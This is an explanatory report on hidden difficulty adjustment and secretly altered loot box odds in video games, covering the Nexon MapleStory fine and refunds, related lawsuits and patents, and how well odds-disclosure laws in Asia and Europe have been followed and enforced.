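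The company had reason to expect that hard levels were good for revenue. Across the first 100 levels, players were more likely to spend money in a round on a harder level (correlation 0.55), but harder levels also lost more players (correlation 0.88). These correlations could not show what would happen if the company made the same level easier, so it ran a randomised trial.

The trial included players who had passed level 20 but had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. The company randomly assigned 41.8% of them to easier boards and kept the rest on ordinary boards as a holdout group. Each midnight, the software checked how much each player in the first group had played in the past seven days. Those who had played slightly fewer than 20 rounds got a 20% higher chance of finding pieces of the same colour together. Those who had played five rounds or fewer got a 100% higher chance,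 along with a 45% higher chance of special pieces. The levels and their goals stayed the same.

| First day of the trial | Ordinary boards | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a round | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per player | 5.57 | 6.81 |
| New levels passed per player | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Rounds in which a player used an extra | 2.29% | 2.04% |
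| Rounds with a real-money purchase, per 1,000 players | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Over the next 30 days, players with easier boards were active on about one more day and played about ten more rounds than the others, an increase of roughly 20%. They also spent more coins and money, contrary to what the company had expected.

Ascarza and colleagues traced the extra spending to two causes. Players on easier boards needed less help, so they were less likely to use an extra in any given round, but they played more rounds. They were also more willing to pay to pass gates, another obstacle the company had designed. Among rounds played by people waiting at a gate, the share with a real-money payment to pass it rose from 0.105% to 0.124%. Players who had just made good progress seem to have been more reluctant to stop for five days.

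The two systems differed, which may explain why this result appears to conflict with the neutral effect on revenue at EA. In the later trial, the company made the game easier for players who were already losing interest, while EA's software could make a round easier or harder for anyone. The games' shops may also have differed. Neither trial shows what happens when a company makes a game harder for its most committed customers.

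It is also unclear whether the players were worse off. They won more often and used extras in a smaller share of their rounds, which most of them would probably have welcomed. But the company changed their results secretly and earned more from them over the following month. In the long run, spending rose most among players who had spent money before. Ascarza and colleagues also show how a company could select the players and moments of frustration for which an easier game would bring in the most revenue.

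### What the patents describe

Patents show more of what game companies have considered. Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues (2018), in *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters within a video game*, an EA patent application, describe adjustments that "may not be detectable". For example, the software can change an enemy's health if the game does not display it, but should adjust something else if the game shows health as a number, because players could notice the change. They contrast this with racing games that speed up a player's car when it falls behind, which players can notice because the car behaves inconsistently.

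The application also lists changes to a character's throwing accuracy, the responsiveness of the controls, and the supply of lives or in-game currency. Some changes would make the game harder. For instance, the system might classify the game as too easy for someone who was passing levels quickly but playing for shorter periods. It could base such predictions on a player's age, location, gender, socioeconomic class and past spending. The US patent office granted the patent in August 2022 with the phrase about detection still in it. A separate EA patent, quoted in Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323*, claims a method for calculating a player's predicted churn rate from their behaviour in the game.

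A patent does not prove that a company has used an invention, and companies often patent ideas that they never put into a product. When EA resubmitted another application on adjusting difficulty in October 2020, the law firm Goodmans noted in *Are you ready for a challenge?* that it was uncertain whether the company would use the system in future games. There is separate proof that part of the 2018 application was used. The application contains the same equations and mentions the same use of random seeds as the paper by Xue and colleagues, which reports results from a live game. No comparable evidence shows that EA secretly altered throwing accuracy or the responsiveness of controls.

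Activision's patent on matchmaking attracted more criticism because its stated purpose was to sell in-game items. The company applied for the patent in 2015 and received it in October 2017. It describes a system that could match a less experienced player with an expert who uses an item the first player might want to buy, such as a powerful rifle. After the purchase, the system could place the buyer in a match where the rifle was especially effective, so that the buyer felt good about the purchase and bought more. Activision said that a research team working separately from its game studios had filed the application, and that no game used the system. Outsiders can't confirm these statements without internal records or test data, but the patent alone isn't a good reason to reject them.

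### The class action against Electronic Arts

Many players of EA's football series *FIFA* were convinced that the company was using its patents. They mainly suspected Ultimate Team, a mode in which people assemble a squad of real footballers and play against others. They can get better footballers by buying loot boxes called packs. If the software secretly made a good squad play badly, its owner might buy more packs to improve it.

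EA denied this in 2018. A community manager quoted in GamesRadar's *EA releases statement refuting claims of dynamic difficulty in FIFA 19* said the company did not use the patented technology in *FIFA* and had designed it to explore ways of helping players who were stuck. Players kept posting videos of their athletes' strange mistakes as proof, but Rock Paper Shotgun found the videos "wildly unconvincing". Strange mistakes also happen in football games without hidden adjustments, so a collection of the worst ones cannot show that they happen too often.

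In November 2020 three players sued EA in a federal court in California. According to PC Gamer's *Class action lawsuit claims EA's dynamic difficulty tech encourages loot box spending*, they alleged that the company had used dynamic difficulty technology in several sports games since 2017 to keep people buying packs. EA called the claim baseless. The complaint, *Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc* (2020), argued that undisclosed adjustment deprived buyers of the benefit of their bargain, because they had paid for athletes expecting the stated ratings and their own skill to decide matches. The plaintiffs argued that if hidden software influenced the results, the athletes were worth less than buyers had been led to believe. They sued under California's laws against false advertising and unfair competition, among others.

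The legal theory was plausible, but the plaintiffs lacked evidence that the software existed in these games. They dropped the case on 11 February 2021, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA dropped*. Electronic Arts said in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that it had given the plaintiffs detailed technical information and access to its engineers, all of which confirmed that the Ultimate Team modes did not adjust difficulty. It added that the technology had never been in *FIFA*, *Madden* or *NHL* and never would be.

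The plaintiffs had a financial interest in proving EA's denial false, so their decision to drop the case after seeing this information supports the denial. But no court ruled on the facts, and the public has not seen what the engineers showed the plaintiffs. The case left much less of a public record than the lawsuit against Papaya, in which the judge described what the company had done with its bots.

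EA's denial is also limited to three sports series and to any use of the technology to give players an advantage or disadvantage in online multiplayer modes. It does not cover games that people play alone, and EA had published the results of adjusting one such game. It also does not directly mention how opponents are chosen. The matchmaking paper's data came from an unnamed game with draws and goal differences, which suggests football, but Chen and colleagues used the data only in a simulation.

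### Should players know?

Developers have a reasonable argument for secrecy. Players who know that a game was made easier for them may enjoy winning less, and those who know that losing gets them an easier board may lose on purpose. Xue and colleagues wrote that hidden adjustments are preferable because players then do not feel "coddled or abused". Mi and Gao (2025), in *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, advise designers not to alter a player's fixed attributes, such as strength, because players can usually see them and the change would "break the concealment". They recommend weakening opponents or strengthening teammates instead, and slightly raising the player's chance of landing a critical hit.

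Mi and Gao tested their system on 100 people, who each played seven types of game with and without it. Participants played longer with the system and gave the games higher scores on an engagement questionnaire. This supports the claim that people enjoy adaptive games, though the trial was small and its players were all aged 19 to 29. It does not show that the adjustments need to be secret, because no group played an adaptive game that disclosed them. To test whether disclosure spoils the effect, a company could give two randomly chosen groups the same adjustments, tell only one group about them, and compare how much each enjoyed the game.

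Secret help may also spoil a game. Denisova and Cairns (2015) warn in *Adaptation in Digital Games* that adapting the difficulty may deprive players of a true sense of challenge and give them a watered-down experience. A player who finally beats a difficult level after a week of trying may care a great deal whether the game secretly made it easier.

Another defence is that adjustment can reduce the pressure on players to spend money. The trial by Ascarza and colleagues gives this some support, since players on easier boards were less likely to use an extra in any given round. But they played so many more rounds that they used more extras overall, and they also spent more money. The lower use per round is therefore not evidence that a company gave up revenue for its players' sake.

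The strongest argument against keeping these adjustments secret is that players can consent to a general policy without being told about each change. A game could state in its settings that it changes the difficulty to keep people playing, and let them turn this off. Most of the surprise would remain. Some players would refuse, which would reduce engagement somewhat, but they have the strongest claim to be asked. A notice that the game "personalises your experience" would not be enough, because players might reasonably assume that the aim is to match their skill rather than to delay their quitting.

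Consent is harder to arrange in matchmaking because helping one player often disadvantages another. A player on a losing streak might happily agree to face easier opponents, but those opponents would then probably lose. A company would need to tell all players that it sometimes gives people matches they will probably lose to keep others playing. Many would object, which suggests that their continuing to play now does not mean they accept the practice.

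As of late 2026, no regulator appears to have specifically required video games to disclose adaptive difficulty or engagement-optimised matchmaking. General consumer law still applies, and the class action shows how buyers might use it when a company sells items whose value depends on fair matches. That law would be harder to use against a free puzzle game that never promised everyone equal boards. Players of such a game might also put little pressure on its maker, because they see only one board at a time and cannot tell how difficult other people's boards are.

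## Paid draws whose odds were secretly changed, 2010 to 2021

A South Korean regulator established that Nexon had changed the odds of a paid draw in *MapleStory* and kept this from buyers for more than ten years. Nexon was the country's largest online game publisher by domestic sales, and *MapleStory* is an online role-playing game released in 2003. The players who sued Electronic Arts, by contrast, never showed that hidden software had altered their matches.

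Characters in *MapleStory* wear equipment with randomly drawn bonuses, called potential options, such as extra damage against bosses. Nexon sold an item called a Cube, which replaced the options on a piece of equipment with a new random set. Some Cubes could also raise the equipment's grade. A player who disliked the result could buy another Cube for about 2,000 won ($1.50) and draw again. Cubes eventually brought in 30% of the game's revenue, according to Asia Business Daily's *Unfair Probability Items... Nexon Hit with 'Largest Ever' 11.6 Billion Won Fine*.

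When Nexon introduced Cubes in May 2010, every option was equally likely. The Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, later found that the company had made the odds worse several times. The table combines two accounts of the KFTC's findings, one by 신, a reporter for the Korean broadcaster JIBS, and the other from TechRaptor's *Nexon apologizes after regulator imposes 9 million fine for violations in MapleStory*.

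| Date | What Nexon changed | What it told players |
|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2010 | Popular options appeared less often | Nothing |
| 4 August 2011 | Certain options could no longer appear twice on the same item | That nothing had changed |
| 2013 and 2016 | Black Cubes became less likely to raise equipment to the top grade, from an initial chance of 1.8% | Nothing |

The false announcement came in August 2011, according to KED Global's *Nexon fined over MapleStory in-game item selling* (2024). The combinations remained impossible until March 2021.

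Even a modest cut in the odds is expensive for players. A player needs 56 Black Cubes on average to reach the top grade at 1.8%, but would need 83 if the chance fell by a third, to 1.2%. Nexon changed the odds for everyone, whereas Papaya chose results for particular players.

### Paying for a result that cannot occur

A simplified example shows how a zero probability affects a buyer. Suppose a Cube costs 2,000 won and fills each of two slots on a piece of equipment with one of ten equally likely options. A player who wants extra boss damage in both slots has a 1/10 × 1/10, or 1%, chance with each Cube, so she expects to use 100 Cubes and spend 200,000 won. If the pair is worth 300,000 won to her and she has no use for any other result, each Cube is worth 1% of that, or 3,000 won, which is more than its price.

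Suppose the company secretly blocks the second boss-damage option. Each Cube is now worth nothing to her, but she still values it at 3,000 won. Failing does not change her mind, because in an honest draw the next Cube has the same 1% chance no matter how many have failed. If she fully trusts the company, she has no reason to stop until she runs out of money.

A suspicious player would stop eventually, but not soon. Say she starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the pair is impossible. After *n* failures, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, puts that chance at

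0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.99ⁿ).

She should stop once it passes one third, because a Cube is then worth less than 2,000 won to her. That takes 225 Cubes, which cost 450,000 won. About 18% of those Cubes give her boss damage in exactly one slot, so she comes within one option of her goal about 41 times. These results encourage her, like near misses on a slot machine, but the combination she wants is impossible.

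신 also describes an event in another Nexon game, *Bubble Fighter*. Nexon announced that players could get a golden number card by using Magic Needles, an item they could buy, but the chance was 0% for anyone who used fewer than six.

### How players found out

*MapleStory* players had tried for years to work out the odds for themselves. *Learnings From The Case of Maple Refugees* (Park, Denoo and colleagues, 2023) describes how players shared the results of paid upgrades on fan forums and estimated how rare each bonus was. These estimates influenced the prices of equipment that players sold to each other. In February 2020 an anonymous player published a chart of estimated odds for "additional options", random bonuses that are separate from the potential options on Cubes. The chart marked some combinations as much rarer than others.

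Players could see from such records that the odds were uneven, but they assumed this was intended. On 18 February 2021, Nexon announced that an update would make all additional options equally likely. The developers called the update a fix, which led players to think the system had been faulty for years. Many had spent heavily on bonuses they valued because they were rare, and the update would make them common.

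The players organised within a day. Pandemic rules prevented them from gathering, so they raised about 8 million won ($7,000) in an hour to send trucks with protest messages on LED screens to Nexon's headquarters and the National Assembly. They also promised to stop spending on the game, which the organisers estimated would cost Nexon at least 1.08 billion won in March. Some players left for a competitor, *Lost Ark*, which gained at least 400,000 accounts in less than two weeks. Park and colleagues caution that players of other games were protesting at the same time, so not all of the new *Lost Ark* players came from *MapleStory*.

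On 5 March 2021, Nexon published odds for the game's paid draws for the first time. Players learned that some of the most wanted results, including combinations of boss damage, were impossible. Many had thought they needed the boss-damage bonus to complete the hardest parts of the game. Park and colleagues say this limit applied to the additional options, while the KFTC's case was about Cubes.

Players could in principle have discovered the impossible results earlier by pooling their records. If they had known that a combination was supposed to appear 1% of the time, about 300 draws without it would have been enough to cast doubt on that figure, compared with the 2,000 needed to detect halved odds. But Nexon published no odds, so players could not tell an impossible combination from an extremely rare one. To rule out a chance of one in 10,000, they would have needed about 30,000 draws, costing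 60 million won at 2,000 won each.

### What the regulator found and the size of the fine

The KFTC opened an investigation on its own initiative in March 2021. The published odds could show that a combination was impossible that month, but not that Cubes had started with equal odds in 2010 or when Nexon had changed those odds.

The investigation also found evidence that Nexon deliberately concealed the changes. Between September 2010 and March 2021, the company posted 449 notices about changes to the game, some of them trivial, but never announced a change that made the odds worse. Staff described the odds internally as something players could discover through adventure. They had an internal instruction to delay replies to players who asked about the odds, because a quick answer would only bring the next question sooner. At a court hearing in 2026, the KFTC's lawyer cited further internal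 documents about the need to conceal the changes.

In January 2024 the KFTC fined Nexon 11.642 billion won ($8.9 million), the largest fine ever under South Korea's e-commerce law. The fine was about 2.1% of the roughly 550 billion won that KED Global reports Nexon made from Cubes between September 2010 and March 2021.

The sales figure overstates what Nexon gained from the deception, since players would have bought many Cubes at honest odds too. Nobody has published an estimate of the extra sales, but if the secret changes raised Cube sales by more than about 2.2%, the extra revenue exceeded the fine. The players' boycott may have been a stronger deterrent than the fine. Park and colleagues report that Nexon's profit fell 18% in 2021, although they do not show how much of the fall the protests caused.

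About a week after the fine, Nexon announced that it would stop selling Cubes, as Asia Business Daily's *Over 10 Billion Won Fine Imposed* reports. Players would instead pay for new potential options with in-game currency.

### What players got back

Kim Junsung was the first player to win a refund in South Korea's highest court. He had sued for the 11 million won he had spent, lost at first, then won about 570,000 won, or 5%, on appeal. According to *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues), the appeal court chose this share after considering the nature of the game, how players trade items, why Kim had bought them and how much he had spent. It did not calculate how much the altered odds had cost him, which would have been difficult because a player who got a poor result might have got the same one at unaltered odds.

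The Supreme Court left this judgment in place in November 2024. The Korea Times' *Supreme Court rules against Nexon in suit over deceptive practices* (2024) describes the decision as the court's first on suspected manipulation of odds by a Korean game company. The decision has limited value as a precedent. Asia Business Daily's *Partial Loss Confirmed for Game Companies in Maple Probability False Advertising Lawsuit* explains that the court dismissed Nexon's appeal under the rules for small claims, without settling the legal principles behind the refund.

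Mediation reached many more people. The Korea Consumer Agency, a public body that handles consumer disputes, collected claims from about 5,800 players. In August 2024 its mediation committee decided that Nexon should repay 3.1% of what they had spent on Red Cubes and 6.6% of what they had spent on Black Cubes. Nexon accepted and agreed to offer the same terms to everyone affected. *Nexon Collective Dispute Mediation Reaches Record Compensation Amount* (walk around, 2024), a repost of the official announcement, put the total at 21.9 billion won for about 800,000 players, an average of about 27,000 won ($20) each.

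The compensation was nearly twice the fine, and most players could not have afforded to sue for such small individual sums. But the offer covered only Cubes players had acquired and used between March 2019 and March 2021, about two of the ten and a half years. Together, the fine and the compensation equal about 6% of Cube sales over the whole period.

### Nexon's defence

Nexon sued in February 2024 to cancel the fine. In its reported arguments, it disputes whether the conduct was illegal, not whether the odds changed. It mainly argues that the KFTC applied a new duty to old conduct, because South Korea did not require games to publish their odds until March 2024. The KFTC replies that it fined Nexon under the e-commerce law, which already prohibited deceptive business methods.

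In April 2026, Nexon and the KFTC presented their arguments to the Seoul High Court, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nexon Claims "Retroactive Regulation" vs. KFTC Asserts "Consumer Deception"*. Nexon's lawyers said the company had only omitted information. They also said the KFTC was inconsistent in accepting that Nexon had never published the odds but calling its failure to announce a change to them deception. They added that there was no evidence that consumers had been misled by not knowing the odds.

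Buyers have other grounds for their expectations when a company may sell a draw without publishing its odds. Players who had used Cubes in the summer of 2010 had experienced equal odds. Nexon announced so many minor changes that players could reasonably expect it to announce a major one. A company that sells random draws also implies that the results people buy them for are possible.

Nexon's defence fails for August 2011, when the company falsely told players that nothing had changed, rather than just failing to disclose the change. The defence is stronger for the later cuts to Black Cubes, because the published findings mention no false statement about them.

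The court also has to decide whether the KFTC acted too late. Nexon made its last change in 2016, five years before the investigation began. The KFTC argues that the deception continued as long as Nexon sold Cubes without correcting players' beliefs. If the court treats each change as a single completed act, a company could escape punishment by hiding a change for long enough.

The judges first planned to rule in December 2025, then postponed the ruling to January 2026 and reopened the hearings the day before that date. In March, according to Inven Global's *Nexon’s MapleStory Appeals Fine as Seoul High Court Resumes Hearing in April*, a judge asked the KFTC why it was arguing that Nexon had lured customers by deception. She suggested that it might be simpler to show that Nexon had used deceptive methods in the sale itself.

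In July the court postponed the ruling again, to 2 September. Lee Cheol-woo, a lawyer who has represented *MapleStory* players, told NewsTomato's *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 116억 과징금 선고 9월로 연기* (2026) that he expected the judges to reconsider the size of the fine rather than cancel the whole decision. Another expert thought the fine could be seen as retroactive. The court did not rule in September either, but reopened the case and scheduled another hearing for 28 October. *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 소송 장기화···28일 다시 법정으로* (정, 2026) reported this the day before the hearing, when almost three years had passed since the fine and no court had decided whether it was lawful.

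### The Sudden Attack puzzle pieces

The KFTC had already fined Nexon 939 million won in 2018 over *Sudden Attack*, an online shooting game in which players could collect 16 puzzle pieces from loot boxes. Bea writes in *Record-Breaking MapleStory Fine Could Threaten a Controversial Video Game Genre* that Nexon implied the pieces came up at random, when some had a tiny chance of appearing. The KFTC found that this misled buyers into thinking every piece was equally likely.

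A false impression of this kind matters more in a collection than in a single draw. If all 16 pieces are equally likely and each box contains one, a player needs about 54 boxes on average to complete the set. If one piece appears in only 1 of every 200 boxes, getting that piece alone takes 200 boxes on average. Because the common pieces come quickly, the player may seem close to finishing when most of the cost is still to come.

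The finding concerned misleading information about the odds, not a secret change to them. Park and colleagues point out that the KFTC acted in this case, where Nexon had misled players about the odds, but took no action at the time over *MapleStory*, where Nexon had disclosed none. They suggest that the regulator may have been busy with other matters. A company watching these cases before 2021 could still have concluded that it was safer not to disclose odds.

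### Granblue Fantasy and the limits of players' records

In Japan, players of the mobile game *Granblue Fantasy* used their own records to challenge its operator, Cygames. Around New Year 2016, the company advertised a higher chance of drawing certain characters, including a new one called Anchira. One player spent about 680,000 yen on 2,276 draws before he got her. Other players compared their results and argued that she appeared much less often than characters advertised in the same way.

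The long losing streak was weak evidence. If the chance of drawing Anchira had been 0.1%, about one player in ten would have failed 2,275 times in a row, and the unluckiest players attract the most attention. Comparing how often different characters appear is a better method because it works even without the official odds. If two characters are equally likely and appear 100 times in total, the chance that a particular one appears 30 times or fewer is about one in 25,000. But the records must include everyone's draws, not just those people chose to post.

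The claim that Cygames misled players remained an allegation. Even perfect records would not have shown that the company lied, because it had promised a higher chance for several characters without promising that their chances would be equal. The records also could not have shown whether Cygames changed the odds during the event. Cygames responded by publishing the odds of individual items and adding a pity rule that let players choose a featured item after 300 draws.

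## Rules that made games publish their odds, and whether they worked, 2012 to 2024

Cygames began publishing the odds of individual items after players complained, and Nexon did the same for *MapleStory* five years later. Between 2012 and 2024, governments, app stores and trade bodies in several countries began requiring this kind of disclosure. It appealed to them because it let companies keep selling random draws while buyers would at least know their chances.

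### From Japan's ban on complete gacha to South Korea's statute

Japan acted first, but it targeted a particular design rather than hidden odds. In a "complete gacha", players who drew every item in a set received a special prize. As with the puzzle pieces in *Sudden Attack*, the last items account for most of the cost. On average, a player needs about 29 draws to complete a set of ten equally likely items, but only six or seven draws to get the first five. In May 2012 Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency announced that complete gacha broke an existing ban on "card matching", promotions that award a prize for collecting a set. The agency applied this interpretation from July.

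Other gacha stayed legal, and Japan left disclosure of their odds to industry codes. The Japan Online Game Association's code, revised in 2016 after the dispute over *Granblue Fantasy*, let companies publish either the odds of each kind of item or only the highest and lowest odds among the rare ones. They could also omit the odds if the expected cost of a rare item stayed within 100 times the price of a draw, or within 50,000 yen. If the expected cost exceeded the limit, they had to state it. Since the expected cost is the price of a draw divided by the chance of winning, a company using the 100-times limit did not have to publish odds of 1% or better.

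Later rules came partly from governments and partly from the companies that run app stores and game consoles.

| Rule and starting date | Who must comply | What buyers must be able to see | Who checks, and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, industry code, 2012, revised 2016 | Members of the trade association | Odds or expected cost, depending on the option chosen | The association; no legal penalty |
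| South Korea, voluntary code, February 2017 | Nobody by law, though it covered foreign games too | Odds | An industry body; a monthly list of violators |
| China, government notice, May 2017 | Operators of online games | Odds of each item, on the purchase page or the official website | Government officials; administrative penalties |
| Apple, December 2017 | Every game in its App Store | Odds of each type of item, before purchase | Apple; removal from the store |
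| Google, May 2019 | Every game in its Play store | Odds, before purchase | Google; removal from the store |
| Console makers and large publishers, pledge of August 2019 | New and updated games on the main consoles, and the signatories' own games | Probability or "relative rarity" | The signatories themselves |
| Taiwan, January 2023 | Operators of online games | Odds, and a warning that buying does not guarantee a particular item | Government; fines after an ignored order |
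| South Korea, statute, March 2024 | Companies with average annual revenue of at least 100 million won ($72,000) | Odds of every item, on the purchase screen or through a link from it | Government; prison or a fine after an ignored order |

South Korea's statute is the most detailed. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) explains that it covers boxes of random items, paid upgrades with random results, and paid attempts to combine items into a better one. Companies must say whether a box is on permanent sale or limited by time or quantity. If they use a pity rule that guarantees an item, they must state what triggers it and the odds of everything the buyer might then receive. Web pages must list odds as searchable text, because some companies had posted long tables as images.

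Apple's one-sentence rule requires developers to publish the odds of "each type of item" before purchase, according to *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023). A developer could read this as permission to give one figure for all "legendary" items, even if one of them is much rarer than the others. The rule also does not mention pity rules or changes to the odds. China's notice does not name pity rules either, but it effectively covers them, because a company that omits a rule affecting the odds has not published the real odds. China also required operators to publish the results of draws and keep records for 90 days, which gives investigators records to check. The console makers' pledge is the weakest, because "relative rarity" need not include a number.

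If a rule requires published odds to be correct, a company must update them when it changes the draw. But a new buyer could not tell from the updated figure alone that the odds used to be better. To notice changes like Nexon's, buyers would need a dated history of the odds or an announcement of each cut.

Under South Korea's statute, a company that publishes no odds, or false ones, commits a punishable offence only if it ignores a minister's order to correct the problem. The penalty is then up to two years' imprisonment for those responsible or a fine of up to 20 million won ($14,500). The Korea Fair Trade Commission can impose larger fines for deception under e-commerce law, as it did in the *MapleStory* case.

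The European Commission and the Dutch and Italian consumer authorities have argued that existing EU consumer law requires games to disclose their odds, because buyers need them to make an informed decision.

### How many games complied

Leon Xiao, a legal scholar, has run much of the research on whether companies follow these rules. He and his co-authors used similar methods in each country. They took the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games, played each for up to 40 minutes or an hour to find a loot box, and looked for its odds. They called the odds reasonably prominent if the game showed them automatically or behind a button that mentioned probabilities, but not if the button was marked only with a question mark.

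| | China, June 2020 | United Kingdom, June 2021 | South Korea, March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in force | Government notice and Apple's rule | Apple's rule | Statute and Apple's rule |
| Games with loot boxes examined | 91 | 75 | 90 |
| Odds found anywhere, including the game's website | 95.6% | 64.0% | Not measured |
| Odds found in the game, or through a link or directions in it | 57.1% | 64.0% | 84.4% |
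| Odds reasonably prominent in the game | 12.1% | 6.7% | 34.4% |
| Odds given for each individual item | Not measured | Not measured | 60.0% |
| Odds accurate | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Xiao and colleagues compared China's disclosure rate of 95.6% with Britain's 64.0% and concluded that law works better than self-regulation. But a Chinese company could comply by posting the odds on its website, and 35 of the 87 companies that disclosed did only that. If the comparison counts only odds that players could reach from inside the game, China's rate falls below Britain's. South Korea, whose statute specifies that the odds appear on the purchase screen, has the highest rate by this measure.

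The location of published odds matters because players mostly notice them where they buy. Xiao, Fraser and Newall (2023), in *Opening Pandora's Loot Box*, surveyed Chinese players. Of the 653 who had seen published odds, 47.6% had seen them only on the in-game purchase page and 11.2% only on the official website.

Some games technically disclosed their odds but made them hard to find. *8 Ball Pool* put them behind a button at the bottom of its settings menu, where one of the two researchers missed them. In one Chinese game, players had to chat in English with a customer support bot to get the odds.

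China's law may also have affected games sold elsewhere. In the British survey, 89.8% of games with loot boxes that were also on sale in China disclosed odds, compared with 60.7% of those that were not. Xiao and colleagues suggest that companies made one version to satisfy Chinese law and released it everywhere. This is plausible, but companies that manage to sell games in China may also be larger and more careful, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

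The improvement of South Korea's statute over its voluntary code is harder to measure, because nobody had surveyed Korean games in the same way before the statute took effect. The industry body had reported compliance above 90%, which is higher than Xiao and Park found under the statute. The industry body probably applied a looser standard, since companies are unlikely to have complied less once the law took effect. A similar survey of the Netherlands in mid-2024 found odds disclosed in only 34.9% of games with loot boxes, but the two markets sell different games.

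The enforcement record is better evidence for the statute. Under the voluntary code, the industry body could only name violators, and the American game *Dota 2* stayed on its list for more than five years. South Korea had its Game Rating and Administration Committee, which also sets age ratings, monitor compliance with the new law. In the law's first 100 days, the committee looked at 1,255 cases and asked for 266 corrections, of which companies made 185. The culture ministry then issued five formal orders, all to foreign companies, none of which had complied by July 2024. The committee said that applying Korean law abroad would be difficult and that it would ask Apple and Google to remove the games if the companies kept refusing.

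Many failures in the Korean survey look like carelessness. The button for viewing odds in *EA Sports FC Mobile* had a broken link. *Brawl Stars* published its odds only in English, on a support website that the game did not link to. Companies were especially poor at explaining pity rules. Of the 47 games that disclosed one, only 12 gave the full list of items and their odds. The survey began on the day the law took effect, a week after the government published its guidance in English, so companies may have done better later.

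The committee has also left a gap that companies can exploit. If a game lets players enter a dungeon a few times for free and sells tickets for further attempts, the committee treats any loot box found inside as free, even if the player paid for that attempt, so the company need not publish the box's odds. The committee reasons that the ticket itself is not random. Xiao and Park call this position nonsensical because it rewards companies for placing an extra step between the payment and the draw. They also point out that the committee requires odds for boxes bought with in-game currency, although buying the currency is not random either.

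In 2022, the British government decided to let the industry regulate itself first. The trade body Ukie published 11 principles for loot boxes, including odds disclosure, and gave companies until 18 July 2024 to follow them. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025) counted a game as compliant only if it gave odds for every loot box found within an hour, a stricter test than earlier surveys had used. Only 8.6% of the games with loot boxes passed.

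This suggests that surveys of one loot box per game overstate how much players can learn, because companies often publish odds for their main loot box but not for others deeper in the game. It does not mean that compliance had collapsed since 2021, because the researchers judged each game by its best disclosure that year.

Xiao and Lund also tested whether anyone enforced the principles. In June 2024 they sent Apple, Ukie and the government evidence of violations they had found since January. All the violators were still breaking the rules months later. Apple has little financial reason to act, since it takes a commission of 15% to 30% on each purchase. Before the study, Xiao had asked Ukie and the government what compliance rate they would consider satisfactory, and both declined to say.

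### Whether the published odds are true

None of these surveys could establish whether the published odds were accurate, because that would require the company's records or a great many purchases. One reward in *Art of Conquest* had a stated chance of 0.0008%, or 1 in 125,000, from a box costing £2.50. To cast serious doubt on that figure, a tester would have to open about 374,000 boxes without winning the reward, at a cost of £936,000.

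Some published odds were wrong or too vague to test. The percentages in *The Sims FreePlay* did not add up to 100%. *Contra Returns* gave ranges such as "0.5%–2%" with no explanation, so the company could cut a player's chance from 2% to 0.5% and the published figure would still be true.

Correct odds for a single draw can also leave out rules that link draws. One game in the Chinese survey, based on the manga *One Piece*, gave each box a 0.5% chance of a top-rarity item, but its published rules allowed no more than two such items in a bulk purchase of ten. This cap is almost harmless, since independent draws would exceed it in only about one bulk purchase in 68,000. A similar cap on common prizes could do much more harm, so buyers need to know about any rule that links draws.

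Players seem to worry more about false odds than missing ones. Of the complaints to South Korea's committee, 49% alleged manipulation and 37% concerned undisclosed odds. The committee can find a missing disclosure by looking at the purchase screen, but it needs records of draws to establish manipulation. Nevada avoids much of this problem with slot machines by having a laboratory examine the software before anyone can play.

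### Belgium's attempt at a ban

In 2018 Belgium's Gaming Commission declared paid loot boxes illegal gambling under existing law. Most countries do not treat most loot boxes as gambling because players can rarely win real money, but *Widespread Suspected Illegal Advertising of Paid Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games* explains that Belgium's definition covers every in-game purchase with a random result. Violators risk fines of up to €800,000, according to *Heavy spenders in digital games*.

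In *Breaking Ban*, Xiao (2023) checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium in mid-2022 and found that 82 still sold random items for money, as did 80.2% of those rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. The British survey had found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100 games a year earlier, so the ban had no visible effect on how common loot boxes were among the highest-grossing games. The Gaming Commission lacked the resources to enforce the ban. Some companies had blocked loot boxes for Belgian users, but Xiao easily got around the blocks. Belgium's justice minister accepted the findings, according to Xiao's project page, *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work*.

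Belgium's ban did keep some loot boxes out of the country. The companies behind *Diablo Immortal*, for example, decided not to release the game there. A survey of the top 100 games can miss the absence of such games, because others take their places. If a company withdrew five popular games with loot boxes and five others like them moved up, the survey would find the same percentage with loot boxes, even if Belgians were spending less on loot boxes.

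In *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”*, the published recommendation from the study's peer review, Karhulahti (2022) noted that nobody knew how companies had interpreted the ban or why they kept selling loot boxes. During the review, he had also warned against treating the results as conclusive proof that the ban was ineffective. He gave the example of Finland, which has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003. Finland does not fine those who refuse, yet helmet use rose from 35% to 60%. The comparison is not very encouraging for Belgium, though, because game companies keep earning money by ignoring the ban, while cyclists gain little by ignoring the helmet law.

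Belgium's experience is therefore evidence against unenforced bans rather than against bans in general. An unenforced ban can make matters worse if parents assume that any game on sale in the country is free of loot boxes. Britain's unenforced disclosure rules carry the same danger. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* reports that a Belgian court asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance in a case against Apple, but the parties settled before the EU court could rule.

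### Do published odds change what people spend?

Governments adopted odds disclosure without first testing whether it helps buyers, and there is still little evidence that it does. The main source on spending is the survey of Chinese players in *Opening Pandora’s Loot Box*. Of its 879 participants, 428 had bought loot boxes, and 362 of those had seen published odds. Of these, 72.4% said that seeing the odds had not changed their spending, and about 16% said they had spent less. About 10% said they had spent more, presumably because some found the odds better than they had feared.

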